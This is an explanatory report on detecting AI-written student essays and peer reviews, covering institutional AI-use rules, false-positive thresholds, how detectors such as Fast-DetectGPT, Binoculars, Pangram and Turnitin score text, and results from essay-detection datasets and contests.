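# Detecting AI-Written Student Essays and Peer Reviews

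## What is a detector of AI-written essays and reviews asked to decide?

A detector of AI-written text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, wrote a given text. Companies such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram sell detectors, and researchers have released free ones. Teachers run them on student essays. People now also run them on peer reviews, the reports in which scholars judge each other's papers before publication. In 2025, Pangram ran its detector on the reviews of a large machine-learning conference.

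A detector works from the finished text alone, but the person who reads its score usually wants to know whether a particular student or reviewer broke a rule. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the steps in between: whether the text resembles machine output, whether a model produced it, whether a particular person used that model, and whether that use broke the rule in force. Each step needs its own evidence, and resemblance in style is relevant to the first two at most.

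### Essays, reviews and the rules for them

Teachers usually need an essay only as evidence of what a student can do. Hao (2026) writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that large writing tests depend on the assumption that an essay reflects the examinee's own thinking and command of language. The concern at ETS, the testing organisation where Hao works, is what scores mean, because an AI-written essay may deserve a high mark and still reveal nothing about the candidate.

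Conference organisers, by contrast, do want the review itself, because it helps them decide which papers to accept. The reviewer guidelines of CVPR, a computer vision conference, give two reasons for keeping chatbots out. Comments must represent the reviewer's original opinions, and chatbots that store conversations would breach the confidentiality of the submissions, which are unpublished. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* add that pasting even a draft review into such a tool can disclose what a paper contains. A detector can help only with the worry about opinions, because a reviewer can break the confidentiality rule without leaving any trace in the review, for example by uploading a manuscript, asking a chatbot to explain it and then writing every word unaided.

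Most rules either ban AI at every stage, as CVPR did for its 2026 reviewers, or allow it only to polish the language of a text whose content a person supplied. The University of Bristol's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in assessments and for studying* includes both kinds. Its Category 1 bans all AI tools, including spelling and grammar checkers. Category 2, the default, allows those checkers and the rewording of occasional phrases, but not of whole sentences. ICLR is the machine-learning conference whose reviews Pangram analysed. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI help with the writing if the reviewer discloses it and also submits the original, self-written assessment. ICML, another machine-learning conference, used a ban and a more permissive rule at the same time in 2026.

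Some rules allow more than polishing. The University of Oxford's *Developing categories for AI use in summative assessment and communicating with students* (2026), a briefing note for course leaders, lists brainstorming and suggested outlines among the uses a course might authorise for a dissertation. Its sample table allows no AI in a closed-book exam essay, except assistive technology for disabled students.

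So an essay that has been through a grammar checker is an offence under one Bristol category and acceptable under the next, even though its words and the detector's score are the same in both cases.

### Between human-written and AI-written

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used old conference reviews to build a dataset that ranges from reviews people wrote without AI to reviews written by AI. For AI-polished reviews, a model received only the human review and was told to improve its grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. For expanded notes, a model received the paper and the key points of a human review, and wrote those points out at length. For AI-written reviews, a model received the paper and the conference's guidelines, and in some cases general reviewing tips.

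Reviews that a model expands from a person's notes are hard to classify. The notes averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so the model contributed at least three quarters of the length, while the person supplied the assessment. Saha and colleagues treat these reviews as breaches of a rule that allows AI only for polishing, because the model elaborated on the person's points, but they concede that "mixed" describes them best.

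Even this range orders texts only from less AI to more, and real writing does not always fit that order. Schnell imagines a writer who accepts an AI outline but composes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Who had the ideas, who fixed the structure, who chose the words and who revised them are separate questions, and the answers can differ within one essay. Whoever labels the examples for a detector must reduce these answers to one label. In Schnell's notation, Z is the full history of a document, Y is the label, and Y = g(Z) for some labelling rule g. The detector must guess Y from the finished text X alone. Even a very accurate detector may be of little use if g labels any text that a model touched as "AI" but the teacher wanted to know who made the argument.

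There is also evidence that AI editing leaves different traces from AI authorship, not just fainter ones. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human-written and AI-written texts with some 273,000 AI-edited ones. Fully AI-written text had a more varied vocabulary (higher lexical diversity) than human text and was less predictable (higher entropy). Edited text had only slightly higher diversity than human text, and its entropy was lower. If that holds generally, an AI-polished essay does not lie partway between its human draft and a fully AI-written essay, and a detector trained on those two extremes can't be assumed to classify it correctly. The experiments in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) are consistent with this. When human documents were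 changed into AI text step by step, some intermediate versions were harder to judge than either the original or the heavily edited versions.

Researchers have responded with finer labels. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes, from human-written through low and high AI involvement to fully AI-generated, while *MixDetect* (2026) treats edited text as a matter of degree. Commercial detectors now offer "mixed" as a third answer. These labels improve on yes or no, but they do not remove the difficulty that matters most to a disciplinary panel. A human draft that AI polished within the rules and an AI draft that a person edited afterwards are both mixed to some degree. Only the second is cheating, but a detector of finished text cannot distinguish between them, as *Humanly* (2026) points out.

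### Two errors and one threshold

Once an institution has decided what counts as AI-written, it can test a detector on texts whose origin it knows. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts not written by AI that it flags. Saha and colleagues count a flag on an AI-polished text as a false positive because a rule that allows AI only for polishing permits such texts. Under a full ban on AI, the same flag would correctly identify a violation.

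Many detectors give each text a score on a continuous scale, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. For example, suppose a hypothetical detector has scored 1,000 human-written and 1,000 AI-written essays from 0 to 100.

| Score | Human-written essays | AI-written essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 950 | 10 |
| 51–80 | 40 | 90 |
| 81–95 | 9 | 600 |
| 96–100 | 1 | 300 |

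Adding up the rows above each possible threshold gives the two rates.

| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 99% |
| 80 | 1% | 90% |
| 95 | 0.1% | 30% |

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. No threshold catches every AI-written essay without flagging some honest students, because the two groups' scores overlap. Schnell shows that if human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error any rule can reach is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never overlap. For the scores in the table, TV is 0.94, so the lowest average error is 3%. A threshold of 50 achieves this, but it flags one honest student in twenty. A university that considers a false accusation much worse than a missed case will raise the threshold to 95 and miss 700 of the 1,000 AI-written essays.

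Rates as low as 0.1% sound fussy until one counts the texts. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, collected over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues point out that a false positive rate of 0.1% at that scale can mean 75 wrongful accusations. (How many of the flagged texts are in fact AI-written depends also on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all those checked.)

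Researchers choose a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of texts of known origin. Saha and colleagues took human reviews from NeurIPS 2013 to 2015 and set the threshold of each freely available detector so that it flagged none of them. At that threshold, one detector, Binoculars, also flagged no human reviews in the main test, but it found only about 22% of the AI-written reviews in the harder part of the dataset, which came from newer models and more varied prompts. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 0.2% of human reviews outside the calibration set, which shows that a threshold with no false positives on one sample can still produce some on another.

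The choice of whose texts to use for calibration also matters. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, sets its threshold to flag only 0.1% of the AI-polished passages in its calibration set. This protects people who use AI to polish their writing, whereas a threshold calibrated only on purely human text doesn't guarantee them that protection.

Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. An AUC of 1 means the detector separates AI-written from human-written texts perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting half. The invented detector has an AUC of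 about 0.99 if essays in the same row count as ties, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it misses seven in ten AI-written essays.

False positive rates from 0 to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector's performance in that range can change the area under the curve (AUC) by at most 0.001. A detector that caught no AI-written texts in that range could still have an AUC of 0.999. This may not matter for sorting many texts into rough groups, but for accusing people, that range matters more than any other part of the curve.

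Small samples also make very low false positive rates hard to measure. Hao's comparison of detectors across different language models tests on 100 human essays, so a single false flag gives a false positive rate of 1%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human texts without a mistake. That is a good result, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would also achieve it about one time in twenty. That rate is fifteen times the 0.1% that would produce 75 accusations at NeurIPS.

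### Why the human texts are old

Measuring any of these rates requires texts known to be written by humans. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nobody can be sure of that by looking, so researchers usually take human texts from before that date and have a language model produce AI versions of them. The human texts used for the audit's test all date from before 2022. Saha and colleagues used reviews from 2017 or earlier so that they would also predate GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

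Using older text ensures that the human examples are human, but they become less representative each year. People do not write in 2026 as they did in 2017, partly because they now read so much machine prose. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) estimated the effect of this drift without using recent human text. They pretended that language models had arrived in 2010, trained detectors on abstracts of scientific papers from that year, and tested them on abstracts from the following decade, all of them certainly human. The share of human sentences that their standard detector correctly classified fell from 85.9% for 2010 to 73.4% for 2020. A popular method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written gave 2.3% of sentences for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, when the true share was close to zero. These were small detectors judging single sentences, and the same study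 suggests that a large commercial one, Pangram, has so far coped with the drift. Still, the errors all involved mistaking human writing for AI writing, which hurts honest writers.

Direct evidence from after 2022 is harder to interpret. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native speakers of English, reports that several detectors gave higher AI scores to human originals written after ChatGPT spread than to earlier ones. One detector's false positive rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4%, but it was already so inaccurate that the increase is weak evidence. Some of the rise in scores may also come from undisclosed AI use in the later texts.

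Old texts have also been public for years, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on the same reviews that Saha and colleagues used to test them. If so, their low false positive rates understate how often they would flag human reviews they had not seen. Saha and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain Pangram's rate of zero, because Pangram reports about one error in 10,000 human texts, but that figure comes from the company itself.

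Ren and colleagues know of no way to get new writing that is reliably human except paying people to write under conditions that rule out AI, and paid writing would also differ from ordinary writing. Testing organisations are better placed than most because supervised exams give them many new human essays, although a timed essay is a poor substitute for a term paper. Peer review has no equivalent of a supervised exam, so the human reviews used for comparison will probably still date from before 2020, while the reviews under suspicion are written now.

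## How do the detectors work?

A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier trained on many texts labelled human or AI. The leading commercial detectors of 2026 are trained, but zero-shot detection uses simpler arithmetic and shows most clearly why some human writing looks AI-generated. Both kinds work on text that nobody has marked in advance, unlike hidden-instruction watermarks, which conference organisers plant in a paper to catch reviewers who give it to a chatbot.

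### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model works through a text from left to right. At each point it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) To score a finished text, a detector runs a model over it and looks up the probability of each word that the writer actually chose. LogLikelihood, the simplest of the detectors that Saha and colleagues tested, averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

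average log-likelihood = (1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of words, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of word i given the words before it. Suppose a reviewer writes "The paper is well written" and a model gives the five words these invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| paper | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| is | 0.20 | −1.61 |
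| well | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| written | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The average of the last column is −1.15. Perplexity, the usual summary of predictability, is e raised to the negative of this average, or about 3.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about three equally likely words. If the reviewer had instead written "The paper is oddly gripping", and the last two words had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.005, the average would fall to −3.36 and the perplexity would rise to 29.

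LogLikelihood flags a text whose average log-likelihood is above a threshold, meaning the text has low perplexity. This works to some extent because a language model learns from many people's writing, so its most likely next word is the one people in general would use. One person expressing a particular thought departs from that habit more often. The first version of GPTZero, in 2023, used the same idea. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), it combined perplexity under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with "burstiness", the standard deviation of perplexity from sentence to sentence, which tends to be lower in machine text.

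Perplexity is an unreliable signal when the prompt is unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem, after a passage GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The prompt makes the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" nearly certain to appear, but a detector has no access to the prompt, so it scores them as very improbable. The passage's log-perplexity was 2.20, higher than the average for human text, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written. Peer reviews have the same problem because most of their unusual words come from the paper under review, which is not part of the text being scored.

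### Comparing the writer's words with likely alternatives

The two best-known zero-shot detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, deal with this by changing the comparison. They measure whether the writer's words are predictable relative to the other words that could have stood in the same places. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define the score as

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

The first term, log p(x), is the log-probability of the whole text. The program keeps the text fixed and draws thousands of alternative words at every position from a language model's probabilities. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities, so d is the number of standard deviations by which the text's log-probability exceeds the alternatives' mean. An earlier program, DetectGPT, was about 340 times slower because it had to rewrite each passage about a hundred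 times and score every rewrite from scratch.

*Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to commercial models that provide access to only a few of their probabilities, gives an example. After the word "President", a model assigns 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald". A text that continues with "Joe" therefore scores higher at that point than one that continues with "Donald". A single word is weak evidence, but the differences add up over a passage. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine-written passages scored around 3 and human-written ones close to 0.

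Fast-DetectGPT also found that the correction for context accounts for most of the improvement over log-likelihood alone. When one model both samples and scores, the formula's numerator is the text's log-likelihood plus the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each point. On text from five open models of the time, log-likelihood alone had an average AUC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50, no better than chance. Fast-DetectGPT, which adds them and divides by σ, reached 0.99.

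Binoculars divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) × log p(v)

At each position i, the inner sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The probabilities p and q come from two closely related models, by default two versions of the open model Falcon. The log-perplexity in the numerator measures how improbable the writer's words were under p. The denominator measures how improbable, on average, words drawn from q would have been under p in the same places. If the denominator were 1.50 for "The paper is well written", B would be 1.15 / 1.50, or 0.77. Hans and colleagues flag texts that score below 0.901, so Binoculars would flag this sentence as machine-written, although five words are too few to judge. The capybara passage scored 0.73 and was also flagged, because words drawn from q would have been improbable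 there too.

These methods worked well on the chatbots of 2023 but work less well on newer models. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of the stories that ChatGPT wrote. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on conference reviews, with AI versions from models released in 2025, and measured an AUC of 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.75 for Binoculars. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines or as inputs to other detectors. Sem-Detect, for example, gives a trained classifier the Fast-DetectGPT score and a comparison of the review's claims with those in AI reviews of the same paper.

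### Learning from labelled examples

Most trained detectors are built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer has already learned to process text, and developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples labelled as human-written or AI-written until its output separates the two. *Vanguard*, a typical free detector, was part of the system that came second in a 2026 detection competition. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 and, by default, classifies text that scores above 0.5 as AI-written.

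What such a classifier learns depends on its training examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, it could separate them perfectly by subject and be useless for any other purpose. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram guards against this. For each human text, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a text of the same kind on the same subject. For a student's essay on the causes of the First World War, for example, the model would write another essay of similar length on the same causes. Because subject and length match, the remaining differences are mostly in how people and models write. The second step is hard negative mining, in which the developers run the trained classifier over a large collection of human text, generate mirrors for the texts it wrongly flags, and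 train it again with both added. Emi and Spero credit this with cutting false positives by orders of magnitude in areas where human text is plentiful, such as customer reviews.

A classifier can have more than two outputs. Pangram and GPTZero both label a document "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". GPTZero does not disclose its architecture or training details, but Saha and colleagues describe the January 2026 version as a neural classifier trained on human text and on the output of several language models. It gives each label a probability, which applies to the whole document and is not a share of its words. Saha and colleagues took the label with the highest probability as its answer. For example, if an essay got 0.45 for "AI", 0.35 for "Mixed" and 0.20 for "Human", it would be labelled "AI", even though the other two labels have a combined probability of 0.55.

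Whether a user counts "Mixed" as AI also changes a detector's apparent accuracy. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages in which models imitated particular authors from samples of their writing. Pangram missed 10.1% of these when only "AI" counted as a detection, and 6.1% when "Mixed" counted too. For GPTZero the figures were 10.8% and 8.8%. Two good detectors may also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles when "Mixed" counted as AI. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that only Pangram classified as AI. The test could not show which detector was right, since nobody knew who had written the articles.

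Trained detectors also become less accurate as new models appear, unless someone keeps retraining them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an older free one, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GPT-2 text. The test used nearly 2,000 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and AI counterparts written by four models from 2024 and 2025. The older detector's AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram's never fell below 0.997 and GPTZero's never below 0.96. Newer classifiers have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned one on peer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.4% of AI-polished reviews when its training data included every model in the test. When they left Qwen-3 out of the training data, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen-3 had polished.

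Trained commercial classifiers, updated as new language models appear, have largely replaced the detectors of 2023 and 2024. General-purpose models may soon rival them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested the most capable ones by prompting them to estimate how much of a text AI had written, with no training for the task. They rarely mistook a human document for an AI one. Models with greater general ability were better at working out whether a human or an AI had supplied the prose, and which had supplied the ideas (a correlation of 0.94). In the same tests, Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, flagged no fully human documents and 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

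### EditLens and the degree of AI editing

EditLens, which Pangram's researchers released in 2025 and built into version 3 of their product, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. To make training data, they had language models edit human texts and then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. They converted both versions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and wording, and calculated the cosine distance between them, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. To check this measure, Pangram hired three people with long experience of AI text to judge which of two passages AI had edited more, and their answers generally agreed with it.

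During training, EditLens receives only the edited text and learns to predict its distance from the original. Pangram designed it this way because a teacher has the submission but not the drafts. EditLens therefore estimates a distance even when there was no original. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* treats scores from one open version of EditLens as human below 0.16, edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-written above 0.63.

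The estimates rank texts only roughly. *SnapJudge* compared EditLens scores with the true degree of editing on several datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The paper's own detector, trained only on yes-or-no labels, reached 0.62. Apparently, an ordinary AI score can rank texts by degree of editing almost as well as EditLens does.

A single number also doesn't show how the editing was spread over the text. *MixDetect* calculates the total amount of AI editing by multiplying scope, the proportion of the text that AI edited, by intensity, how strongly it changed those parts. An essay with one paragraph that AI rewrote completely can then have the same total as an essay that AI edited lightly throughout, though a teacher may well feel differently about the two. To separate them, MixDetect scores each word. Neither measure shows who supplied the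 ideas. As Duarte and colleagues point out, a thoroughly polished human review can get much the same EditLens score as an AI-written one.

### From windows to a document score

Commercial detectors usually divide a long text into windows, score each one and combine the results. NeurIPS (2026) gives the clearest account of how Pangram does this. The conference's organisers used version 3.3.2 to screen submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if the probability is above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. For example, a 3,000-word essay might be divided into ten windows, and if Pangram flags seven of them, the essay scores 70%.

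A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, not that AI wrote every word. If AI wrote 200 of the 300 words in each window, and that was enough to put each window above 0.75, the essay would score 100% even though a person wrote a third of it. The NeurIPS organisers cut the ends off passages of about 100 words and had a model complete them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which AI had supplied 20% or less of the text. If that holds for longer windows, an essay with a few AI sentences in every window could score 0%. The test used only ten passages, so the 20% figure is a rough guide.

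The score depends a lot on the size of the windows. On ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT, the average score was 100% with the usual windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but give the classifier less text to judge. Among the real submissions, 42.7% scored 90% or more with the usual windows, compared with 12.7% with 100-word windows.

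Accounts also differ on what the number for each window means. NeurIPS describes it as a probability. Pangram's guide to version 3 defines it as the magnitude of AI assistance, from 0 to 1, as one would expect of a detector based on EditLens. A value of 0.8 could thus mean a strong chance that AI text is present or a large amount of AI editing, and neither translates into a percentage of words. Pangram also labels each window, with grades of AI assistance between "human" and "AI-generated". *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counted every window with a label other than human-written. An essay in which every window was labeled "lightly AI-assisted" would score 100% by that method and 0% by the NeurIPS one.

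A detector's scores can change between versions even when its classifier stays the same. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3.1 used the same model as 3.3 and differed only in how it divided documents of over 450 words. Version 4 has since replaced version 3, which Pangram kept available until 30 September 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2026). *Pangram 4 review*, a summary of the new model card by the software company eesel AI, says that version 4 processes text in windows of 512 tokens (roughly 380 English words) and labels every token. In the informal trials of version 4.1 in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), identical sentences still received different labels when the text around them changed. Anyone who quotes a Pangram score as evidence needs to give the version and the method of counting.

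Turnitin cuts a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words so that it can judge each sentence in context, according to a 2024 account from the University of Southern California (USC). Its score is the percentage of "qualifying text", broadly long-form prose, that its model determines to be AI generated. This is not necessarily a percentage of the whole submission, according to the company's current guide, *AI writing detection in the classic report view*. If a 2,000-word lab report contains 800 words of continuous prose and the rest is tables and lists, a score of 50% refers to about 400 words. Turnitin shows scores of 0% and 20% to 100%, but replaces scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are possible in that range, according to the company as quoted in UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide for teachers.

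### Why formulaic prose and short texts cause trouble

Hans and colleagues say Binoculars measures how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated a text. People can also write texts that a model could have generated. The clearest case is the US Constitution, which appears so often in training data that models can predict nearly all of it. Binoculars gave it a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range. Of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested, three fell on the machine side of the threshold.

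Formal writing has a milder form of the same problem. Stock phrases such as "the paper is well written and easy to follow" are predictable to a model because so many reviewers have written them. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly adjust for this, since the words they use for comparison are also more predictable in a conventional passage. But text that always uses the standard phrase still scores as more predictable than those comparison words. Careful writers in conventional genres write this way, and people who learned a language from example sentences may too. Editing can also make a text more predictable by replacing an odd word with the expected one.

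Trained detectors risk flagging human writing that shares habits the classifier has learned to associate with AI. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, the word "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. A student who likes both words writes a little more like an AI editor than most people do, even without having used one. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of style and found that the most influential features differed markedly between two collections of texts. The classifiers did well on the collection they were trained on and much worse elsewhere. Those were small models, and Pangram uses hard negative mining to correct this kind of error, but that can only correct for the kinds of human writing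 its developers have collected. Ordinary revision by a person seems less of a risk, at least with MixDetect, a recent detector whose scores hardly changed when people edited other people's text.

Short texts are hard to classify because chance affects their scores more. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of ½ and two others ¼ each at every position. A chatbot picks the likeliest word three times in four, and a person picks it half the time. For texts of a given length, the Fast-DetectGPT score then depends only on how often the writer picked the likeliest word. If texts are 16 words long, flagging those with 13 or more such picks would wrongly flag about 1% of human texts and catch only 40% of the chatbot's. If they are 100 words long, flagging those with 62 or more would have the same false positive rate and catch over 99% of the chatbot's.

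Real detectors are also less reliable on short texts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram made slightly more errors on short passages, and that GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable for texts under 50 words. Vendors therefore set minimum lengths. Pangram 3.1 required 75 words (Emi, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 3.1*, 2026), and Turnitin needs 300 words of qualifying text. Peer reviews meet these minimums, though often not by much. Reviews in Saha and colleagues' dataset are about 350 words long and mostly fit into a single Pangram window, so Pangram usually makes one judgment per review, compared with about ten for a 3,000-word essay.

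## How well are fully AI-written student essays detected?

The best detectors find nearly all fully AI-written student essays when the essays resemble their training data. When the language model, the students or the type of assignment changes, accuracy may fall slightly or collapse, and a detector's score on its own test set is a poor guide to how much it will fall.

Most of the evidence comes from texts far shorter than a 3,000-word term paper, because many of the human essays come from exams and supervised exercises, where students answer a set question in a few hundred words. Researchers generate the AI-written essays by giving a language model the same question or a similar one.

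### The first datasets of school essays

In late 2023 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a competition to detect AI-written school essays. Its dataset is called AIDE (AI Detection for Essays). Students had written the human essays in answer to set questions, but the organisers released hardly any AI-written ones, so competitors had to make their own. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) describes the detector that finished seventh among 4,358 teams. Its developers trained it first on about 500,000 AI texts from a general corpus, then on AI-written essays. Thorat and Caines later tested it and eight other detectors on six kinds of writing, from tweets to essays. Its average AUC was 0.82, lower than six of the others. Most of that material was outside the competition's scope, so the result is only weak evidence about essays, but it suggests that a detector that does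 well in a contest may do less well on other text.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidding the Ghostwriters*, built another early dataset, AIG-ASAP. The human essays come from ASAP, a collection of American high-school students' essays on eight topics, which researchers use to develop automatic marking. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, produced the AI versions by writing from the question alone, polishing a student's essay, or continuing from a student's opening sentence. Peng and colleagues labelled all of these essays as AI-written, although many courses would allow the polishing.

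The table shows how three free detectors did, without any further training, on the essays that models wrote from the question alone.

| Detector | Student essays wrongly flagged | ChatGPT essays caught | GPT-4 essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT | 30.8% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| CheckGPT | 0.5% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| RoBERTa-QA | 10.2% | 93.3% | 93.1% |

A school would do better with CheckGPT than with RoBERTa-QA, which Peng and colleagues call the best performer. CheckGPT misses a few more AI-written essays, but it wrongly flags one honest student in 200, compared with one in ten for RoBERTa-QA. ArguGPT catches the most AI-written essays but would wrongly flag three honest students in ten. *Benchmarking AI Text Detection* (Pudasaini, Miralles and colleagues, 2025) also found ArguGPT and other leading detectors of the time considerably unreliable across different kinds of text.

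These essays were easy to detect partly because the models relied on the wording of the question. On one ASAP topic, the word "technology" appeared 1.9 times in the average ChatGPT essay and 0.5 times in the average student essay. Detection fell towards chance once Peng and colleagues replaced some of the words in the AI-written essays.

### A contest in English and Arabic

The Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, held with the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025, was a harder test because its organisers changed the questions and the instructions between training and testing (Chowdhury, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 2*). For training and development, the organisers took human essays from existing collections, mainly language exams such as TOEFL and IELTS in English and three collections of learners' and students' writing in Arabic.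 They kept only essays that students had written by hand or under supervision. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, wrote the AI essays. The prompt gave the model a question, a word limit and a role to play, such as a university student from Korea with medium English who was preparing for the TOEFL exam.

The final test used a new set of essays called GRACE. Its human essays came from university students recruited to write 350 to 500 words in 30 minutes, and from some English assignments that students had submitted earlier. GPT-4o wrote half of the AI essays from scratch. Its prompt told it to pick a topic, invent ten related ones, choose one of those, and write from the point of view of a randomly chosen profession without mentioning that profession. Claude 3.5 produced the other half by rewriting and greatly expanding the human essays.

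| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Essays for training and development | 3,437 | 4,591 |
| Test essays by students | 365 | 95 |
| Test essays by GPT-4o, from scratch | 400 | 100 |
| Test essays by Claude 3.5, rewriting a student's | 365 | 98 |
| Competing teams | 25 | 21 |
| Best macro-F1 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Median macro-F1 | 0.951 | 0.938 |
| Baseline macro-F1 | 0.478 | 0.461 |

The organisers ranked teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for AI-written and human-written essays. The F1 score for AI-written essays is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged essays that are AI-written) and recall (the true positive rate). The best English system misclassified one of the 1,130 test essays (99.9% accuracy). It used a classifier trained on the internal representations that Llama 3.1, an open language model, produced for every token in each essay. The best Arabic system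 misclassified four of 293 essays.

These scores were not easy to get. The organisers' baseline, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, got 49.5% of the English test essays right, while labelling every essay AI would have got 68%. The words that separated human from AI essays in training evidently didn't help with new questions and instructions, but the leading systems had learned patterns that carried over. Their success with the Claude essays also shows that a thorough AI rewrite of a student's work can be about as easy to detect as an essay AI wrote from scratch.

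Still, a detector chosen in advance would probably do worse than one mistake in 1,130, because the winner was the best of 25. The team that won the Arabic contest came fifteenth in English, with 0.873, and the team that came second in Arabic came sixteenth, with 0.842. Three English entries did worse than the baseline.

The human and AI essays were also written under different length instructions. The recruited students had a limit of 500 words, while Claude was told to expand the text extensively and GPT-4o to fill at least a page. A detector that relied partly on length could have done well on these essays but would be much less useful against a student who asks a chatbot for 500 words. It is hard to know how much this affected the results.

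The English test included only 365 human-written essays. Even if the winning system flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%, or 80 of every 10,000 human-written essays.

### When the language model changes

In the COLING challenge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 wrote the test essays and also some of the training essays. Hao examined how well a detector works on essays from a model it has no examples from. The study uses two public questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. One asks whether governments should refuse to fund research whose consequences are unclear, and the other asks whether one must study a society's major cities to understand it. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 200 essays of about 500 words on each question. Hao added 100 human essays per question.

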